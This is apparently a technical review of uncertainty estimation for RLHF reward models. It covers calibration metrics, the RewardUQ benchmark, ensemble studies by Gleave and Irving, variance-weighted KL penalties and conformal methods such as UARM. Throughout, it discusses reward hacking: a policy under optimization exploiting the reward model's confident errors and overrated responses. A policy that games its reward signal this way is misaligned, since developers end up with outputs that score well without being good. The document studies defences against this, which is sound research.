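Training a policy against every candidate ensemble takes a lot of compute, so researchers often test uncertainty estimates on comparisons that already have labels. These tests take little enough compute to cover many methods and backbone sizes. They show whether an uncertainty estimate identifies the reward model's errors on ordinary responses, but an optimized policy may write very different responses.

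### Calibration and confidence

A reward model is well calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

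$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}(B_m)-\text{predicted}(B_m)\big|.$$

A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. A single reward model can also have a low ECE without any estimate of its own uncertainty.

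*RewardUQ* tests such estimates by putting an interval around each score, $r\pm s\,u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty (for an ensemble, the standard deviation across members) and $s$ is a chosen multiplier. The intervals for two responses give confidence bounds on the preference probability. If one response scores $2.0\pm0.3$ and the other $0.5\pm0.4$, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. The lower bound is 69%, from the smallest plausible lead of $1.7-0.9=0.8$, and the upper bound is 90%, from the largest, $2.3-0.1=2.2$. The prediction counts as confident because the intervals don't overlap, or equivalently, because the lower bound is above 50%.

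Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs of responses. On 60 pairs it gives the higher-scored response a 60% chance of being preferred and is right 36 times, so it is perfectly calibrated on that group. On the other 40 it gives a 90% chance but is right only 32 times, or 80%, so it is off by 10 points. The ECE is therefore $0.4\times0.1=0.04$. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If the intervals separate on 30 of the 100 comparisons and the model is right on 26 of those, the confident-true rate is 26% and the confident-false rate is 4%.

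*RewardUQ* also measures a bound calibration error, which counts only violations, such as a lower bound above the observed frequency, so extremely wide intervals get a perfect score of zero. Zero-width intervals also score fairly well. Their bound error is exactly half the ECE (it would be 0.02 in the example), because each comparison enters the test once in each order and overestimates and underestimates therefore balance. A low bound error is good evidence only if it is well below half the ECE and the intervals still separate many pairs.

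A ranking score combines the two confident rates with the accuracy $W$:

$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{W+\alpha(1-W)}-\frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-W)+\alpha W},\qquad \alpha=0.2.$$

The example above scores $0.35-0.09=0.26$. This score can favour a model that makes a larger number of confident errors. The paper's appendix describes two models that are each right on 100 of 110 comparisons. The first is confident in 40 of its correct predictions and 2 of its wrong ones, and the second in 70 and 5. With $\alpha=0$ they tie, but with $\alpha=0.2$ the second scores 0.52 and the first 0.33. The score may suit a developer who wants to identify reliable training data, but it is less suited to defending against reward hacking, because the policy can exploit those confident errors.

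### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries, and the ensembles did poorly. The pretrained models had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving started each ensemble member from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the data.

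The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and the amount of training data. Accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries was modest, rising from 60.7% for single models of the smallest size to 64.8% for the largest. A reward model's predicted probabilities can thus be well calibrated even when it is wrong on more than a third of comparisons.

Gleave and Irving next used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label. If disagreement reflects gaps in what the members have learned, labelling those comparisons should improve the models more than labelling random ones. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and requested a label for the one with the most disagreement, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

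Labelling random pairs might have been hard to beat on this task, so the researchers also measured directly how well the variance between ensemble members tracked the ensemble's error. They trained an oracle reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. For each test comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted preference and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the members' variance was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. It also rose modestly with the number of parameters. Training members on different random halves of the data instead of all of it made no significant difference.

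Gleave and Irving blame shared pretraining for making the ensemble members alike. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each model stays close to its pretrained starting point, but that closeness also limits how much the members differ. They guessed that several smaller models, each pretrained separately, might therefore give better uncertainty estimates than copies of one large model.

The signal is better than its correlation of 0.36 suggests, although that correlation explains only 13% of the variation in error. In the Gaussian example based on *POETS*, even a perfect signal had a correlation of only 0.45 with the squared errors of individual responses. Randomness in individual errors also lowers rank correlations, though these behave slightly differently. The ensemble of 42 may therefore have achieved much of what was possible. The active-learning result is a separate reason to doubt the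 signal, although Gleave and Irving note that summarization is a narrow task.

They also suggest, by extrapolating from their results, that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough. Under the Gaussian model with the same variation between responses, however, a three-member estimate has 58% of the correlation an infinite ensemble would have, and a 42-member estimate has 95%, so thousands of members would raise the correlation from 0.36 to only about 0.38. The improvement from 3 members to 42 is roughly what one would expect if extra members only made the estimate of disagreement less noisy.

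### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* covers more methods and much larger backbones. Its main backbones are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the widest range of sizes among these studies. It tests the two methods that require more training only up to 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Backbone weights | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
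| Head ensemble | 20 small networks that use the same embedding | Frozen | 32 billion |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head | Frozen, with trained adapters | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks applied before the final layer | Fine-tuned | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Spread of plausible weights in the final layer | Frozen | 32 billion |

The dropout method trains a policy directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is implicit in how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the original policy did. Switching off different parts of the final embedding changes that probability, which produces a spread of rewards.

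The researchers trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and a mixture made for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tuned on UltraFeedback alone, choosing the settings with the highest ranking score among those with an ECE below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of labelled pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

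Backbone size and initialization made the most difference. The tests compared general-purpose Qwen3 models with Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models that Skywork had already trained as reward models. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head gained most from the Skywork models because they can't change the embeddings they receive. They did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout on the general-purpose backbones.

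The paper recommends starting from an existing reward model, but the benefit may come from the additional preference data rather than the initialization itself. Skywork had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, over 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. The heads' disagreement also can't reveal any mistakes that Skywork's training left in the frozen embedding.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The interval multiplier $s$ may have influenced these results, since it was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A smaller multiplier narrows the intervals, so more predictions count as confident, whether they are right or wrong.

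The ensemble sizes were fixed at 20 heads, 8 adapters and 20 dropout masks, so the experiment can't show whether more members improve the signal. Comparing the head ensemble with the adapter ensemble also mixes the effects of method and ensemble size. The researchers deliberately trained no policies, so that they could judge the uncertainty estimates apart from the complications of reinforcement learning.

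### Larger backbones and overconfidence

Ranking scores improved with backbone size, but the gains shrank as models grew. The researchers attribute this to larger models being more overconfident, which the score penalizes. Their calibration plots, which compare Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, don't support that explanation in the usual sense of "overconfident". The smaller model made more predictions close to 50%, and when it was more certain than that, it was slightly overconfident. The plots also stop well short of 32 billion parameters, so they don't show calibration at the sizes where the gains were smallest.

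The two observations can both be true if larger models are confident more often. An invented example with 1,000 comparisons shows how:

| Invented results | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 750 | 850 |
| Confident and correct | 300 | 600 |
| Confident and wrong | 30 | 27 |
| Confident predictions that are wrong | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Errors that are confident | 12% | 18% |

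The larger model is more reliable when it is confident, but its uncertainty estimate misses a larger share of its errors. The paper's detailed results are consistent with this pattern, since the confident-true rate rose faster with size than the confident-false rate fell. But they don't establish it, because the confident-false rate can't be higher than the error rate, so it starts low and has little room to fall. The diminishing returns could also come partly from accuracy, which levelled off with size in some settings and counts towards the ranking score.

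These explanations could be separated by plotting the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. This difference is the ranking score with $\alpha=0$, which doesn't reward accuracy directly. The width of the intervals at each size would also help. If heads on a larger backbone agree more, as the random-feature theory suggests for wider networks, their intervals could shrink faster than their errors.

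The head ensemble showed the clearest problem with a large backbone. On ordinary Qwen3 models, its bound calibration error rose sharply at 32 billion parameters, where its ranking score was also poor. Most other configurations kept the bound error below 0.04 and the ECE below 0.10. *RewardUQ* suggests that the largest model was prone to overfitting. The problem could be peculiar to one backbone, but there is no similar ensemble at 32 billion parameters to check this against, because the Skywork models stop at 8 billion and the adapter ensemble and dropout stop at 4 billion.

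Together with Gleave and Irving's results, this is moderate evidence that uncertainty estimates improve with size among small models, but only weak evidence about large ones. A developer who moves from an 8-billion-parameter backbone to a 32-billion-parameter one should recalibrate the intervals instead of assuming they improved along with accuracy.

### Disagreement among heads on one Gemma model

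Reward heads that share a backbone can still give very different scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 comparisons, then added nine more linear heads and trained only the heads. On preferred responses from RewardBench, the variance across the ten heads ranged from about 3 to 14. Differing zero points can't explain all of this variance, because the heads also differed considerably in how much higher they scored preferred responses than rejected ones.

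The ten reward models, which the paper calls independently trained, use the same embedding and differ in only 2,048 weights each. For linear heads on a fixed embedding, the standard loss is convex, so heads trained to completion on the same data should agree about comparisons like those in the data. Training lasted about 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which could move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most. Some of the models' disagreement may therefore be left over from their random starting weights.

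Banerjee and colleagues didn't check whether the heads disagreed more on comparisons they got wrong. In one of their examples, the heads' scores varied widely for a correct answer about who created Superman. The experiment shows that reward-model scores can depend heavily on random choices in training, but it doesn't show that disagreement identifies errors.

They did train policies with this ensemble. Instead of lowering the reward for an uncertain response, they multiplied its KL penalty by the variance $\sigma^2$ across the heads:

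$$R(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The variance-weighted penalty lets the policy move freely where the heads agree but keeps it close to its starting point where they disagree. The test compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with this penalty to 80 trained with ordinary PPO, using a reward model based on Llama 3 8B to score the results. The average gold reward was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 with ordinary PPO, not a significant difference. But the variance in gold reward between policies was 0.012 with the penalty, compared with 0.076 for ordinary PPO, and the share of policies that did worse than the initial one was 5% rather than 29%.

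The gain in consistency is real, but the pattern of disagreement may not have caused it. If the variance on the policies' responses was similar to that on RewardBench, the KL penalty was several times stronger than under ordinary PPO. A stronger penalty can make training more consistent even if it is the same for every response. Comparing the method with a fixed penalty of the same average strength would isolate what the uncertainty estimates contributed.

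The method also removes protection when an ensemble most needs it, which is when all the heads overrate a response by similar amounts. The variance is then close to zero, and so is the KL penalty. The paper's theorem that the variance-aware policy is less likely to do worse than the initial one excludes this case by assuming that the errors have known variances and average zero, with no shared error.

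Other experiments in the paper meet that assumption by design. Banerjee and colleagues asked language models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for a range of plausible scores, drew the training reward at random from the range, and treated the midpoint as the truth. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, penalizing uncertainty cut the chance of doing worse than the initial policy from 36% to 7% when Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the scores, but only from 48% to 41% when Gemini 1.5 Flash did. The advantage in consistency shrank when they restricted the scores to a narrower scale, which made uncertainty more similar across responses. Penalizing uncertainty can therefore help when the uncertainty estimates are right and vary enough, but these experiments can't test whether a real ensemble's estimates are right.

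### Deep ensembles and other estimators

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares a deep ensemble, which consists of complete networks, with more than a dozen other methods. The data are ratings rather than comparisons, and they cover helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All the methods start from a reward model based on Llama 3.

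The paper's own method, UARM, applies conformal calibration to its predicted quantiles. The researchers set aside 20% of the training data and widen or narrow the intervals until about 90% of the held-out ratings fall inside. If new responses come from the same distribution, then on average at least 90% of their ratings should also fall inside.

To compare methods, the researchers measured prediction error on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The baseline used a random half.

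| Method | HelpSteer, R² / squared error | UltraFeedback, R² / squared error | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² / squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 1.481 | 0.850 / 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.369 / 0.437 | 0.607 / 0.949 | 0.863 / 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.473 | 0.881 / 0.110 |
| UARM | 0.543 / 0.387 | 0.794 / 0.383 | 0.985 / 0.013 |

The deep ensemble is only slightly better than random selection by R², but much better by squared error, which it reduces by 29%, 68% and 36%. The two measures differ because R² divides the squared error by the variance of the ratings in the selected half. On UltraFeedback, the implied variance is about 1.3 in the ensemble's half and 3.4 in the random half. The ensemble therefore selected responses with more similar ratings, which lowers R² even when the predictions are accurate.

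UARM does best on both measures, but its squared error on HelpSteer is only 11% lower than the ensemble's. The comparison also mixes prediction accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because each method produces both. A method could have a low error on its selected half because it predicts well everywhere. Reporting each method's error on a random half would show how much the selection contributed. The table includes only one deep ensemble, so it gives no evidence about ensemble size.

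The paper also proposes a way to use the intervals in GRPO, which normally scales each reward by the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. UARM multiplies the result by

$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance of the response}}.$$

With a signal variance of 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence on training, and one with a noise variance of 16 keeps 20%. This reduces the influence of uncertain low scores as well as uncertain high ones, so unlike subtracting the variance, it is not pessimistic.

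According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the reported experiments test only the reward model on fixed data. The conclusion lists evaluating downstream RLHF as future work. The results support using UARM to find ratings that a reward model predicts well, but they do not yet show that it protects against overoptimization.

### Calibration after optimization

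UARM's calibration set comes from the training distribution, and the paper warns that its intervals may become less reliable if the distribution shifts severely during policy optimization. Optimization systematically produces such a shift because KL-penalized training weights scores exponentially, as *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains.

Suppose that all responses to a prompt have the same gold reward, and that a reward model scores 99% of them correctly but overrates the other 1% by three points. Its intervals contain the gold reward only for the first group, so they are right 99% of the time on ordinary data. Optimization makes the overrated responses more common, so the intervals are right less often even though the reward model and its intervals haven't changed. With a KL coefficient of 1, the overrated responses make up 17% of the policy's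 output, and the intervals are right 83% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.5, these figures are 80% and 20%.

If the calibration set contains enough of these responses, developers can give them more weight to match the optimized policy. Weighted conformal prediction, one of the methods in the UARM comparison, does this. In the example, a set of 1,000 responses from the initial policy would contain about ten overrated ones. If only one in a million were overrated, the set would almost certainly contain none, and reweighting could not reveal the problem. A policy could still learn to produce them if the reward model overrated them enough.

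Data from another source are not an adequate substitute for responses from a policy trained against the reward model. Gleave and Irving also tested their models on news summaries, outside the Reddit data, and found good calibration overall. But a new topic changes the responses without selecting the ones that the reward model overrates, as policy training can. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the policy's effect to adaptive data analysis, where earlier results influence which data an analyst looks at next, so the usual guarantees for fresh samples no longer apply.

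Process reward models, which score partial solutions, are often trained to predict the chance that a particular policy will finish the solution correctly, so the correct score changes when the policy does. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates this effect from the model's ordinary prediction error. In its experiments, using a weaker policy led to scores that were too high on average, especially on mathematics problems unlike the training data. An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, whose quality doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so a new policy changes only which responses the model has to score.

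That shift does not necessarily make every uncertainty signal worse. Bukharin and colleagues found that uncertainty was much more strongly related to gold reward among adversarial responses than among ordinary ones. An ensemble that ranks errors poorly on RewardBench could still help detect when a policy starts producing strange responses, even if its intervals are far too narrow. Developers could test this without running PPO by labelling best-of-n winners at increasing values of n and measuring calibration and error ranking separately at each value.
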